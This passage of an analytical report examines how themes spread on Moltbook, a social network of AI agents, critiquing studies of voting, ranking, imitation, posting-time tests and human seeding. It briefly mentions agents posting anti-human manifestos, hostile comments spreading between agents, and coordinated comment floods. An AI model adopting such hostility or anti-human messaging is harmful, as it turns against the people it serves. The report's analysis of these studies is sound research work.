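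A correlation of 0.317 means that one quantity accounts for about 10% of the variation in the other. Some of the correlation could come from mixing two kinds of post, since templated token posts mostly get neither votes nor comments and conversational posts often get both. But De Marzo and colleagues found a similar rank correlation, 0.321, among posts with at least one comment and one upvote, so the link isn't just a difference between ignored posts and the rest. Interesting posts could still be attracting both votes and comments, without either causing the other.

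Upvotes also grow more slowly with the size of a discussion on Moltbook than on Reddit. De Marzo and colleagues found that average upvotes grow with the number of comments to the power 0.79, so a post with ten times the comments has about six times the upvotes, compared with about ten times on Reddit. They tested whether downvotes, the poster's standing, the age of posts or arguments in the comments could explain the gap, but none did, and the cause remains unknown. Votes are therefore a weaker guide to what agents are discussing on Moltbook than they are on Reddit.

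Among posts that De Marzo and colleagues followed for 72 hours, the average post had 99.4% of its final upvotes by the end of the first day. A loop that depends on votes must therefore have most of its effect within that day. The daily snapshots are too far apart to show whether votes speed up during it, as they should if the loop is running. The average is also a poor guide to the few posts that became very popular, because it counts every post equally.

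### Do posts that fit in get more votes?

If votes amplify themes, posts on a submolt's usual subjects should score better than posts that stray from them. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this across 42 submolts in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*. (The first author is not the Li who wrote *The Moltbook Illusion*.) They measured each post's conformity as the cosine similarity between its embedding and the average embedding of all other posts in the same submolt that week. A fridge-door post would have high conformity in a week when most posts in m/fridgedoor made the joke.

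The team then fitted this equation to 348,212 posts by 5,818 agents:

log(1 + score) = β₀ + β₁ × conformity + controls

The controls include post length, how long the agent had been active, and separate adjustments for each submolt and week. The estimate of β₁ was 0.28, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.26 to 0.29. As a check, the team shuffled the scores among posts within each submolt 100 times and refitted the equation. The coefficient then averaged 0.0008, so chance is very unlikely to explain the original result.

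The effect is small, though. Suppose one post is 0.2 closer to the submolt's average than another, which is a fairly large difference. Assuming natural logarithms, its 1 + score would be about 6% higher (0.2 × 0.28 = 0.056), so a post that would have scored 4 would score about 4.3.

Li and colleagues call conformity the strongest correlate of a post's score because its coefficient is larger than those of the controls, but these coefficients aren't directly comparable because the variables have different units. One unit of cosine similarity is the difference between an unrelated post and a perfect match, while one unit of log length is the difference between a 100-word post and a 272-word one.

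The direction of causation is also uncertain. Agents may prefer posts on familiar subjects, or posts that stray from a submolt's subject may be worse. Popularity could also make a post look more conformist, because the weekly average includes posts written after it. If agents imitate a popular post later that week, the average moves towards it. Li and colleagues don't claim that voting causes anything. They also left out m/general, where most posts on the site appeared.

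A small advantage can add up if it also affects ranking. But under Reddit's formula, a 6% higher score lifts a post about as much as being posted 20 minutes later, which would rarely make much difference to what agents see.

### Karma

Karma explains even less. Reddit's ranking formula doesn't include the author's karma, so a well-known agent's post starts with no advantage. Karma could still help if agents see an author's total and are impressed by it, but the available data can't isolate that effect.

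Posts by agents with high karma get more attention. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 95.8% of posts by agents with more than 1,000 karma got some engagement. De Marzo and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.483 between an author's karma and a post's upvotes, which is stronger than the link between upvotes and comments. Both figures are partly circular because upvotes on a post add to its author's karma.

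In the data from Zerhoudi and colleagues, an agent's karma has almost no correlation with its total number of actions (0.050). They also describe karma as extremely unequal, but give its Gini coefficient as 0.966 in one place and 0.935 in others.

Some of the largest karma totals are hard to explain by votes on posts. The agent with the most karma had about 235,000 but only four posts. If each post had matched the highest upvote count in the dataset, the four would have received 31,432 upvotes in total. Comments are unlikely to account for the rest, since all 6.7 million comments on the site received only 851,483 upvotes. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that these accounts got their karma from something other than participation. Missing or deleted posts could also explain the gap.

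*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that upvotes and comments had a negligible influence on what agents posted next. This suggests that karma does not spread themes by leading agents to write more of whatever earned them votes.

### Most agents meet through posts with few votes

The main evidence against amplification comes from how agents first encountered each other. Li's analysis of Moltbook's first two weeks covered 67,836 pairs of agents in which one had commented on the other's post. For each pair, Li took the first such comment and recorded how many upvotes the post had at the time.

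| How the first contact happened | Share |
|---|---|
| Post with fewer than 10 upvotes | 85.9% |
| Post with 10 to 99 upvotes | 12.8% |
| Comment that mentioned the other agent by name | 0.8% |
| Post with 100 to 999 upvotes | 0.5% |
| Post with 1,000 upvotes or more | Under 0.1% |

After the security outage, 87.7% of these contacts came through posts with fewer than 10 upvotes, so the pattern was stable. If agents had mainly been reading a list of the site's most popular posts, many more contacts should have come through posts with hundreds of votes.

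The figures don't rule out an important role for ranking. A post with fewer than ten upvotes may still have been near the top of a hot list, especially in a small submolt where three votes are a lot. Under Reddit's formula, a post with nine votes ranks about level with a one-vote post that is almost 12 hours newer. Li labels all these posts "new", but upvote counts can't show which feed an agent was reading.

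First contacts also leave out repeat visits. Li estimates that about 60% of ordinary comments were on posts with fewer than ten upvotes, compared with 85.9% of first contacts. Popular posts therefore seem to have received more attention from agents than the table suggests. The comment data cover only 11.6% of the comments made in those two weeks.

Most importantly, an agent could see a popular fridge-door post in the hot feed, leave no comment, and write its own version an hour later. This contagion through ranking wouldn't appear in the first-contact data.

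Votes amplified themes even less in comments. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, 97.3% of comments had no upvotes, so sorting a thread by votes would leave nearly all its comments tied. Voting therefore can't have done much to spread a catchphrase from comment to comment.

### How much of a cascade could ranking explain?

A rough calculation shows where ranking could matter. Suppose the 24,000 agents from the earlier example each check in every half hour, at evenly spread times, and 95% of them fetch the ten newest posts while 5% fetch the hot feed. The 5% is a guess, since nobody knows the real share.

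At the posting rate of 31 January, about 250 agents see an ordinary post in the 20 seconds before it drops out of the ten newest. A post that spends half an hour or more in the hot feed reaches all 1,200 agents that use that feed, nearly five times as many. With the original four-hour interval, the ordinary post would reach only about 32 agents, while a post that stayed in the hot feed for four hours would still reach 1,200, almost 40 times as many.

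So even a little-used hot feed can give one post an unusually large audience, which could start a cascade or make one start much sooner.

Once the theme has spread, the newest-posts feed exposes agents to it more often than the hot feed does. If 600 agents have each posted once about fridge doors, and each post gets about 250 readers through the newest-posts feed, the posts are read about 150,000 times, compared with 1,200 for the original post in the hot feed (counting each agent once per post). Most agents that come across the theme now do so in an ordinary post with few votes, which is consistent with Li's first-contact figures. From this point, ranking has little effect on whether the theme keeps growing.

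The hot feed can play even this limited role only if new posts can enter it, and in the period Zenity Labs observed, they mostly couldn't. A theme that grew from three posts to six hundred in two days during that period almost certainly didn't spread through the site-wide hot feed, unless one of the posts already stuck there had introduced it.

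## Do individual agents imitate posts that do well?

A popular post spreads its theme only if some readers then write about the same thing. An agent might write more posts like its own successful ones, or it might copy other agents' popular posts. Two studies of Moltbook reach opposite conclusions about whether votes change what agents write, largely because only one compared its results with what chance would produce.

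### How a post could stay with an agent

An agent can imitate a post only if it has read the post and the post, or a note about it, is in the prompt when the agent next writes. Suppose Sprat reads Pilchard's fridge-door joke at its 9:00 check-in and publishes something at 9:30. The joke can influence the new post if it is still in the context window, the text the model can process at one time.

By default, what an agent read earlier is probably still in its context when it checks in. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, check-ins run in the agent's main session, where it also chats with its owner. Owners can choose a fresh session for each check-in, but a change note in OpenClaw's *Generated Docs Artifacts* (2026) dates that option to 14 March, after the data in both studies end. According to the note, a fresh session saves about 95,000 tokens (fragments of words) per check-in, so check-ins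 before then could carry a lot of earlier reading. The latest version turns check-ins into ordinary scheduled jobs, but OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* describes a default check that still uses the main conversation.

The context is temporary. OpenClaw's *Session management deep dive* describes a daily reset at 4:00 a.m., after which the next message starts a new session. If a session gets too long before then, the software replaces the older part with a summary and keeps the recent part word for word. If the joke was in the older part, it would stay in the context only if the summary mentioned it. The page describes a later version of OpenClaw, so some defaults may have been different in February.

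After a reset, Sprat has to rely on its memory files. Papers disagree about whether Moltbook agents had lasting memory, but the 3 February version of OpenClaw's *Memory* (2026) describes these files, so they already existed when the data were collected. At the start of a session, an agent reads its daily notes for that day and the day before. If Sprat notes the joke on Monday, the note will be in the prompt for sessions that start on Monday or Tuesday. From Wednesday, Sprat would see the note only if it searched for it or had copied it to MEMORY.md, the long-term file. *Exploring Silicon-Based Societies* (Lin, Shih and colleagues, 2026) adds that an agent is allowed to edit SOUL.md, its personality file, as long as it tells its owner. A catchphrase saved there would be in the prompt for every session.

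Accounts run by scripts probably had little or no memory. The busiest long-lived account that Zerhoudi and colleagues studied performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds between them, far too fast for a model to read a post and write a reply.

### Agents that drifted from their profiles

If agents learn from votes what to write, their posts should change after one scores well. *MoltNet* looked for this change in 9,214 agents that had a persona description of at least 50 characters, at least three posts, and a positive score on their highest-scoring post. It measured the cosine similarity between each agent's description and its posts, before and after that top post.

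The average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256, and 71.0% of the agents moved away from their descriptions. Agents with higher top scores were more likely to do so. The team concludes that social rewards pull agents away from their stated identities.

Even if that is right, it isn't evidence of imitation. An agent that repeats its own success should write posts that resemble the successful one, and the comparison doesn't measure that resemblance. Sprat, for example, could drift away from a profile about data backups by writing about fridge doors, football or anything else.

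It is also doubtful that the votes caused the drift, because similarity to the description was already falling with time in the same dataset. Among agents active for at least seven days, the running average for posts and comments fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 by the seventh. If these agents were equally active every day, days two to seven averaged about 0.47, or 0.04 below the first day. Similarity fell by 0.09 around the top post. Time alone may not explain all of that drop, but similarity would have declined somewhat after almost any post from the middle of an agent's history.

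Token posts could explain much of the rest. These crypto commands, known as MBC-20, made up 57.2% of all posts in the dataset, and the team doesn't describe removing them from this comparison. Suppose an agent chats during its first week and then starts claiming tokens. Token posts rarely get votes, so its top post will almost certainly be a conversational one from before the token posts began. If ordinary posts stay at a similarity of 0.345 and a token command scores 0.10 (a guess), the average falls to 0.256 once slightly more than a third of the later posts are token posts, even though the agent's conversation hasn't changed.

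The agents may also have had little persona to drift from. In a separate test, their posts matched their own descriptions barely better than those of random agents. The team paired posts and comments with random agents' descriptions and set a threshold that only 5% of these pairs exceeded. When posts were paired with their own author's description, 5.83% exceeded it.

As a control, the team could shuffle each agent's scores among its posts, treat the post that now has the highest score as the hit, and measure the drift around it. If similarity fell just as much as it did around the real hits, the votes would not explain the drop.

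### Posting more after a hit

*MoltNet* also reports that agents post more after their top post, especially agents with high karma. Across about 45,000 agents, the share of an agent's posts that came after its top post averages around 60% for agents with the most karma and falls to about 35% for those with a karma of about 5.

These figures look different next to what chance would give. If an agent has n posts and each is equally likely to be the top one, the expected share after it is

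(n − 1) / 2n

If votes had no effect on agents, the expected share would be 33% for an agent with three posts, 45% for one with ten and just under 50% for one with a hundred. Agents with little karma tend to have few posts, so a share of 35% is roughly what they would have without any effect from votes.

The 60% at the top is harder to explain this way, since chance alone can't produce an average above 50%. Reward is one possible reason. Another is that many top posts came early, either because the agents' later posts were token commands or because each post got less attention once the site was flooded. The measure also counts posts rather than posting speed, so an agent that published once a day for ten days and had its top post on day three would score 70% without ever posting faster.

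### Do agents move towards their own successful posts?

The socialization study (*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*) tests imitation more directly, using data up to 8 February. It splits an agent's posts into consecutive groups of, for example, ten. It then checks whether the posts in the next group are closer to the three highest-scoring posts in the current group and further from the three lowest-scoring ones.

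The calculation uses the average embedding of each set of posts, with distance defined as 1 minus cosine similarity:

Δtop = dist(next, top) − dist(current, top)

Δbottom = dist(next, bottom) − dist(current, bottom)

Net Progress = Δbottom − Δtop

Suppose Sprat's three best posts are about fridge doors and its three worst are about backups. Suppose also that each post is represented by a list of two numbers instead of several hundred, and that the averages are (1, 0) for the top posts, (0, 1) for the bottom posts, (1, 1) for all ten current posts and (4, 3) for the next ten.

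| | Distance to top posts | Distance to bottom posts |
|---|---|---|
| Current ten | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Next ten | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Change | −0.09 | +0.11 |

Net Progress is 0.11 − (−0.09) = 0.20, so Sprat has moved towards what earned votes. A value of zero would mean its relative closeness to the two sets hadn't changed.

The team then shuffled the scores among the ten posts and repeated the calculation. Shuffling preserves the agent's writing, including any drift over time, and breaks only the link between posts and scores. *MoltNet*'s comparison lacks this control. Real Net Progress centred on zero, and its distribution almost exactly matched the shuffled one. The result was the same when the team compared short runs of words instead of embeddings.

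Agents may not have known how their posts did. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of authors never commented in their own threads, which suggests that many didn't return to them. However, an agent can check a score without commenting. Scores also carried little information. In a group of ten where six posts have no votes, the "worst" three are an arbitrary pick from the six, and the "best" may be ahead by a single vote.

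### Do agents move towards posts they commented on?

The same team used an event study, a comparison of behaviour before and after a particular event, to look for influence between agents. The event here is a comment on another agent's post. The team took, for example, the 20 posts that the commenter wrote before the event and the 20 it wrote afterwards, and calculated how similar each set was to the post it had commented on:

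change = average similarity after − average similarity before

Say Sprat comments on Pilchard's fridge-door post. Sprat's previous 20 posts have an average similarity of 0.20 to that post, and its next 20 average 0.23. Pilchard's post may have influenced Sprat, or the whole forum may have been talking more about memory that week. So for about three in ten events, the team also picked a random post from the same day that the agent hadn't commented on. If Sprat's similarity to the random post also rose by 0.03, from 0.18 to 0.21, then commenting on Pilchard's post made no visible difference.

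On average, agents didn't write more like the posts they had commented on. Across all the events, the changes in similarity centred on zero and largely overlapped with the random comparison.

The average may not represent ordinary agents well, though. Full windows require 40 posts from the commenter, and the average author in the dataset had 7.5. Commenting was even more concentrated, with ten accounts writing about 42% of all comments. If some of these accounts were scripts that never showed the post to a model, they couldn't have imitated it, and including them would pull the average towards zero. The timing of comments could also hide an effect. An agent that comments on Pilchard's joke because it has been writing about its own memory all week starts out close to the post, so it has less room to move closer.

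### What these tests could miss

The two studies contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest, because an agent can drift away from its profile without moving towards anything popular. The socialization study's data also stop the day before the biggest flood of token posts, which *MoltNet* includes. The studies do conflict on whether votes steer content, and there the null result is more convincing because it has a proper baseline.

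However, this null result concerns lasting changes in what an agent writes, and a theme can spread without such changes. If Sprat tells the fridge-door joke in one of the 20 posts after its comment, that post might have a similarity of 0.80 to Pilchard's while the other 19 stay at 0.20. The average would then be 0.23, so one joke could account for the whole +0.03 change in the example.

Very few agents need to imitate a post for its theme to keep going. A theme holds steady if each post leads to one more on average. On the rough estimate in the previous section, an ordinary post in the newest-posts feed had about 32 readers when agents checked in every four hours, and about 250 when they checked every half hour. It would therefore be enough for one reader in 32, or one in 250, to write a similar post. If agents that comment copy at the same rate as other readers, the average change in the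 event study would be about 0.001 or 0.0001. Changes that small wouldn't be visible in a distribution centred near zero, so the test can rule out agents gradually turning into copies of one another, but not a fridge-door craze.

Long windows make a brief effect even harder to see. Moltbook allowed one post every 30 minutes, so an agent needs nearly ten hours to make 20 posts at the maximum rate, and about a week at three posts a day. A joke that Sprat remembers only until its session resets could affect one or two posts at the start of that week and none of the rest.

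Neither test covers the most obvious kind of imitation, in which an agent reads another agent's popular post and writes its own version without commenting on the original. Net Progress covers only an agent's own posts. The event study covers other agents' posts, but only those the agent commented on, and it doesn't separate popular posts from unpopular ones. Both tests would have missed the agent in the ChatBotKit log, which saw one account dominating the hot feed and chose a similar topic, unless it had also commented. Language models follow what is popular in experiments where researchers control what agents see, so this kind of copying is at least plausible on Moltbook.

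### Signs that agents react to what they read

Other findings in *MoltNet* suggest that what agents read does affect what they write, at least in the short term. When a post was hostile towards another agent, 13.7% of its comments were hostile too, compared with 3.6% under other posts. After a hostile early comment, 25.9% of replies were hostile, compared with 11.1% otherwise. The agent has the post in its prompt when it comments, so it doesn't need to remember it. A divisive subject could still explain part of the difference by provoking each agent separately.

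Reactions to the token posts show agents writing in one submolt about what they had read elsewhere. The team examined 160 submolts that had nothing to do with crypto. Token commands appeared in 47 of them. Agents discussed the commands in ordinary language in 886 posts across 90 of the submolts, including 60 where no commands had appeared. About a third of these posts were complaints, such as "my feed is 90% JSON blobs" (JSON is the machine-readable format that the commands use). Agents posting in those 60 submolts must have learned about the commands elsewhere, most likely from the feed, though an owner could also have mentioned them.

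An agent that complains about token posts is reacting to what it read, not imitating it. If hundreds of agents complain after seeing the same flood of token posts, their complaints share a common cause, and the agents needn't have read each other's.

### Copied wording

Moltbook also contains a lot of identical text, which looks like clear evidence of copying. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covers the site's first three and a half days and reports that 34.1% of messages, about 44,000 of 129,000 posts and comments, were exact duplicates of what it calls viral templates. Fewer than 14,000 of the messages were posts, so at least two thirds of the duplicates were comments.

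Counting duplicates can't establish that the templates passed from agent to agent, as "viral" suggests. One script can post the same comment 5,000 times without any agent picking it up from another. Exact repetition is even a slightly doubtful sign of imitation, because a language model that picks up the fridge-door joke will normally reword it unless the text is very short or something tells it to reproduce the exact wording.

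*MoltNet* reports a template rate of 30.4% for post titles, counting any title that appears at least three times. The definition doesn't require three different agents, so an account that reuses its own title qualifies. Some repeated titles also came from elsewhere, such as "Hello Moltbook!", which is in the site's sample code. The rate also leaves out many templates. Token commands made up 57.2% of posts, so if the template rate is also a share of posts, nearly half of the token posts, at a minimum, must have had titles that appeared only once or twice. A serial number in the title would be enough to keep a post out of the count.

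The highest duplicate rate comes from Lin and colleagues, who measured submolt descriptions rather than posts. On 30 January they collected 12,758 descriptions and discarded 8,317 of them, or 65%, because the same text appeared more than three times. They attribute these duplicates to "land-grabbing" scripts that register communities in bulk, much as people buy up web addresses, so the figure is not evidence that agents copy each other's posts.

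Before testing for influence, the socialization study removed posts that appeared more than 1,000 times without variation. That is sensible if scripts wrote them, but it also removes the most successful templates from a search for copying. The study still noted thousands of token-minting posts during the period it covered, and treated them as a sign that agents can coordinate quickly when there is something to gain.

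Those token commands are the best candidate for copied wording on a large scale. They have a fixed structure, with one field that names the MBC-20 protocol and another for the operation. A model might know the Bitcoin scheme that inspired them, but it could not have guessed the Moltbook version's name. Each agent that posted one must have got the format from another agent's post, a web page or an owner who told it to start minting.

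## Did people or agents start the themes that spread?

An agent may post a theme because its owner told it to. Moltbook doesn't record when this happens, so researchers rely on indirect signs. Li concluded from the timing of posts in the forum's first two weeks that people started most of the themes that made headlines, including claims of consciousness and a lobster religion. People probably started some of them, but the timing evidence is much weaker than that conclusion suggests.

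### Measuring the gaps between posts

An agent that a timer wakes should post at fairly regular intervals. A person who prompts an agent by hand does so whenever they feel like it. Li measures regularity with the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the gaps between an account's posts:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps / mean gap

The standard deviation measures how far the gaps typically lie from their mean. Suppose Pilchard and Sprat each publish five posts in 16 hours:

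| | Gaps in hours | Mean | Standard deviation | CoV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilchard | 4, 4.5, 3.5, 4 | 4 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| Sprat | 0.5, 1, 0.5, 14 | 4 | 5.8 | 1.44 |

Both post equally often, but Pilchard looks like a machine on a timer and Sprat doesn't.

Li leaves out comments, since agents often write them in reaction to something, and ignores gaps of less than a second. An account needs at least five posts to get a score, which excludes 82% of the 55,932 accounts. The other 9,838 fall into five classes:

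| Class | CoV | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very regular | Under 0.3 | 584 | 5.9% |
| Regular | 0.3 to 0.5 | 926 | 9.4% |
| Mixed | 0.5 to 1.0 | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| Irregular | 1.0 to 2.0 | 3,722 | 37.8% |
| Very irregular | Over 2.0 | 1,665 | 16.9% |

Li treats the first two classes as autonomous (15.3% of scored accounts) and the last two as human-influenced (54.8%).

### Automatic accounts can be irregular too

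Very regular timing is good evidence of a timer, because few people would post every four hours, day and night, for a week. Irregular timing is much weaker evidence of a person, because agents can post irregularly too. *Autoreflection* raises this objection to Li and notes that an agent may respond to a mention, retry after hitting a rate limit, run out of tokens, or be running on a laptop that somebody closes.

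Shutting a laptop overnight is enough by itself to make an autonomous agent's posting look very irregular. Suppose an agent posts every half hour from 9:00 to 17:00 without any prompting, and its owner then shuts the laptop until morning. Each day has 16 gaps of half an hour and one of 16 hours. The CoV of these gaps is 2.6, which puts the agent in the very irregular class.

An agent can also check in like clockwork and decide not to post. If it posts at each check-in with probability p, independently of what it did before, then

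CoV = √(1 − p)

An agent that posts at one check-in in six scores 0.91. It would have to post at more than three quarters of its check-ins to score below 0.5. Moltbook instructed agents to consider posting, not to post every time, so many ordinary agents should score near 1.0, Li's threshold for human influence, without any human help.

An agent that followed the instructions exactly could also look human, because the check-in interval changed on 5 February. An agent that posted every four hours for four days, then every half hour for the next five days, would score 1.2.

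Zerhoudi and colleagues found this kind of irregular timing in 99 of the 100 highly active agents they studied. About a quarter of the gaps between these agents' actions lasted less than a second, too short for a person to write anything. The accounts acted in rapid bursts and then went quiet, as a script does when it works through a batch. The comparison with Li isn't exact, since they included comments and counted any CoV of 0.7 or more as irregular. But their results show that a plainly automated account can have a high CoV.

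Another way of detecting human control gives a much lower figure. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied Li's cut-off to 10,659 agents that the team had matched to their owners' Twitter accounts. The cut-off flagged 2,142 agents, roughly half of the 39% or so that had the three posts needed for a score, which is close to Li's own result. The team also looked for signs of a human daily schedule, such as few posts overnight or more than 12 hours of silence, and this flagged 942 agents, less than a quarter of the same group.

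No one has checked either method against accounts whose owners' behaviour is known. Li compared timing with other possible signs of human involvement, including promotional language and the owner's Twitter profile, and found no significant association with either. Li concludes that each signal captures a different kind of human influence, but the same result would appear if timing had little to do with human influence.

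The site's daily rhythm doesn't settle the question either. Luo and colleagues report that posting was spread almost evenly around the clock, with a normalised entropy of 0.984, where 1 means that every hour had the same number of posts. But the score can be close to 1 even when posting is uneven. A site that got twice as many posts in 12 hours of the day as in the other 12 would score 0.982. Gautam and colleagues found a modest rise between 05:00 and 14:00 UTC, which they attribute to the time zones of owners starting sessions.

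Even a perfect timing test would show only what triggered a post, not who chose its subject. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study of manipulation on Moltbook, notes that owners can write an agent's beliefs, topics and posting rules into its configuration files. If an owner writes "promote the lobster church" into such a file and never touches it again, the agent's posts would pass the timing test even though the owner chose the theme. *Manufactured Authenticity* (2026), a study of online markets, uses Li's idea more safely by treating regular timing as a sign of automation.

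### Tracing six themes to their first posts

Li searched for keywords linked to six themes, found the earliest match for each, and looked up the timing class of the account that wrote it.

| Theme | First match (UTC) | Timing of first account | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | 28 January, 19:25 | Irregular or very irregular | Human-seeded |
| Crypto promotion | 29 January, 00:42 | Irregular | Human-seeded |
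| Crustafarianism | 29 January, 20:40 | Irregular or very irregular | Human-seeded |
| Anti-human manifestos | 30 January, 01:01 | Mixed (0.88) | Human-seeded |
| "My human" | Not given | No score | Suggested by the platform |
| Secret languages | Not given | No score | Mixed |

The founding post of Crustafarianism, the lobster religion, announced that "63 Prophet seats remain". The phrase "my human" is a special case because Moltbook's own instructions contained similar wording.

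The result Li stresses, that none of the six themes came from a clearly autonomous account, is close to what chance would produce, even if timing identified human control perfectly. Only four of the first accounts to post these themes had a score, and only 15.3% of all scored accounts count as autonomous. Four scored accounts picked at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time (0.847⁴ = 0.51) and at least three irregular ones about 39% of the time.

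The first post that matches a theme's keywords may also have little to do with the theme. Li's keywords for consciousness include "awareness" and "existence", and the first matching post was about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li calls this post "consistent with careful human composition", but a language model can easily write one like it.

Its author seems to have been an agent called Dominus, which had a thread on error correction across fields. According to *Autoreflection*, at 20:34 the same evening, in the seventh post on the site, Dominus posted explicitly about whether it was conscious. That night it also published a 601-character comment less than half a second after its previous one, so software must have submitted both. A person could still have suggested the subject, or prompted the posts while a script handled the comments.

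Li found 14,783 posts and comments about consciousness. The timing of the first one can't explain why other agents wrote the rest, whether a person or an agent was behind it. Language models already wrote plenty about machine consciousness before Moltbook existed, so many of these agents might have raised it without seeing an earlier post.

### What happened around the outage

Li's other test uses the security outage, after which every agent needed a new login key. Li reasons that themes that depended on people should have shrunk until those people came back, while themes that agents kept going on their own should have survived.

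| Theme | Share before | Share after | Fell by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-human manifestos | 0.43% | 0.06% | 7.22 |
| "My human" | 17.2% | 4.4% | 3.93 |
| Crustafarianism | 0.51% | 0.18% | 2.88 |
| Consciousness | 10.2% | 4.0% | 2.53 |
| Crypto promotion | Not given | Not given | 2.48 |
| Secret languages | 0.75% | 0.48% | 1.55 |

Li counts a theme as human-seeded if its first account was irregular or its share fell by more than half. The manifestos qualified only because their share fell. "My human" would have qualified too if Li hadn't put it in a separate category, so the rule doesn't distinguish themes that people planted from themes that the instruction files encouraged.

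Most of the falls look less remarkable beside the general change in what agents posted. Casual social posts fell by 60%, a factor of 2.5, over the same period, and consciousness, crypto promotion and Crustafarianism fell by about as much. The fall in crypto promotion also doesn't fit Li's explanation well, because promotional posts overall became more common after the restart and Li says the owners behind them were the quickest to return.

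The number of manifestos fell far more than the number of casual posts. A few owners may have lost interest or failed to renew their agents' keys. That would be evidence that people were involved in this theme, but the end of a fad would produce the same drop.

The login reset doesn't reliably separate autonomous agents from human-influenced ones, because even an agent that posted on a perfectly regular schedule needed its owner to restore its access. Li's paper gives conflicting accounts of what followed. In one passage, human-influenced accounts returned first, making up 87.7% of those that posted within six hours. In another, agents on timers "resumed posting before human operators re-engaged", and the autonomous share rose from 9.2% before the outage to 47.9% between 3 and 6 February. The overall share of irregular accounts is also 36.9% in the first passage but 54.8% in the main results.

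The outage could have made the returning accounts look human. An agent with ten gaps of exactly four hours between posts has a CoV of 0, but one additional gap of 44 hours raises it to 1.5. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second, but not the gap that the outage left. If that gap stayed in the data, an agent that posted every four hours for the whole two weeks would have a CoV of about 1.0, and one with a shorter record would usually score higher. Early returners would then look irregular because they had posted before the outage, whether or not a person was prompting them.

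It is also unclear how long the outage lasted and whether it was complete. *Autoreflection* cites posts from 2 February, and Zerhoudi and colleagues report a spike in activity around 1 and 2 February. Some agents could evidently post while the site was supposed to be offline, which makes the outage a poor natural experiment.

### Themes in posts and replies

On average, 91% of the material on these themes was in top-level posts rather than replies. The share was 88.3% for consciousness and 97.1% for the anti-human manifestos. Li takes this as a sign that people broadcast the themes, since a theme passing between agents should show up in their replies to each other.

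But an agent that reads a top-level post about the lobster church and then writes its own has also picked up the theme from another agent. Moltbook's checklist gave agents regular opportunities to do this, and most threads never got beyond direct replies to the original post.

The 91% share in top-level posts is probably too high as well, because Li's dataset has only 11.6% of the comments from the period. If the missing comments mentioned the themes as often as the collected ones did, the 9 comments in the data would correspond to about 78 on the site. With 91 posts, the share in top-level posts would then be 54%. This correction is rough because Li mostly collected comments from busy threads.

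Li also measured how content changes along chains of replies, using 267 threads in which at least one reply received a reply. The method fits an exponential curve to the average number of words at each depth d:

y(d) = a × e^(−λd) + c

Here a is the amount that fades, c is the level that remains, and λ is the rate of decay. The half-life, ln(2)/λ, is the number of steps down the chain it takes for half of a to fade.

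| Thread started by | Words in post | First reply | Reply to the reply | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-influenced account | 119 | 65 | 16 | 0.58 steps |
| Autonomous account | 67 | 68 | 38 | 0.72 steps |

Li interprets the shorter half-life to mean that human influence fades faster as agents talk among themselves. But the measurements are word counts, which can fall even when a theme survives. An agent can answer a 119-word sermon about the lobster church with "Praise the Claw", which continues the theme in three words.

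The curve doesn't fit the figures well, either. With a half-life of 0.58 steps, the second drop should be about 30% as large as the first. In the human-influenced threads, the average length fell by 54 words and then by 49. In the autonomous threads, it rose slightly before it fell. Replies deep in a thread are short in these data, but that doesn't show that agents forget what people told them.

### How many people owned the agents?

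If a few people ran most of the accounts, they could have made a theme look popular without any agent copying another. Wiz, the security firm that found the site's exposed database, reports in *Hacking Moltbook* that about 17,000 people owned 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each.

Zerhoudi and colleagues report almost the opposite. They found 106,916 Twitter handles linked to agent profiles, and all but eight had exactly one agent. They conclude that there were no bot farms.

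The two teams counted different things at different times. Wiz counted every account registered by the end of January, while Zerhoudi and colleagues collected profiles until 9 March, by which time many more people had joined. Luo and colleagues found that only 20,894 of about 1.6 million registered agents had ever posted by 2 February. Of these, 17,745 had a linked Twitter account, which is close to the number of owners Wiz found. The figures would be consistent if most owners had one agent that posted and scripts had created most of the other agents.

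So the ratio of 88 to 1 is very weak evidence about who wrote the posts. But counting handles can't rule out bot farms, because one person can open many Twitter accounts. Of the handles that Zerhoudi and colleagues found, 71.1% had a default picture and no biography. Li found that 31% of the agents in the first part of the data belonged to groups of three or more with nearly the same name, such as the 167 agents called "coalition_node" plus a number. Some of these groups will be coincidences, such as the 125 agents with names based on "Gpt", but it is unlikely that 167 people independently chose "coalition_node".

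An account's owner may not have written its posts. Wiz reported that a person could post as an agent with an ordinary web request, and that until a flaw was fixed, anyone could take over an account or edit existing posts. Gal Nagli, who found the flaw, told Fortune (2026) that nobody could verify whether a post came from an agent or a person posing as one.

### Accounts that commented together

The clearest case of suspected coordination involves the four accounts that flooded the site with comments on 5 February. Li names them as EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone. Together they wrote 131,399 comments, or 32.4% of all those collected up to that date. At least two of the four commented on each of 877 posts, typically 12 seconds apart.

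Li concludes that a single person ran all four. The 12-second gap doesn't prove this, since comments from separate scripts that reply to every new post would also arrive within seconds of each other. The stronger evidence is that all four did nearly everything on the same day. If one person did run them through four Twitter handles, Zerhoudi and colleagues would have counted four independent owners.

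These accounts don't seem to have pushed a common theme. Comments by the same account were unusually varied, with an average cosine similarity of 0.157, compared with 0.258 for ordinary accounts. Li acknowledges that this is evidence against a single operator, though one person could have used many different prompts. An account can write a tenth of the comments on a forum without making any phrase more common.

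Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *MoltGraph*, looked for coordination across the site. They defined an episode as several agents acting on the same post or comment within a short time, and found that 98.3% of episodes lasted less than a day. Posts with episodes had about six times as many early interactions as similar posts without them. Much of that difference follows from the definition, which selects posts that several agents reacted to quickly. Independent agents reading the same feed would also produce episodes, and the team says its labels don't prove coordination.

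### A theme can start with a person and still spread between agents

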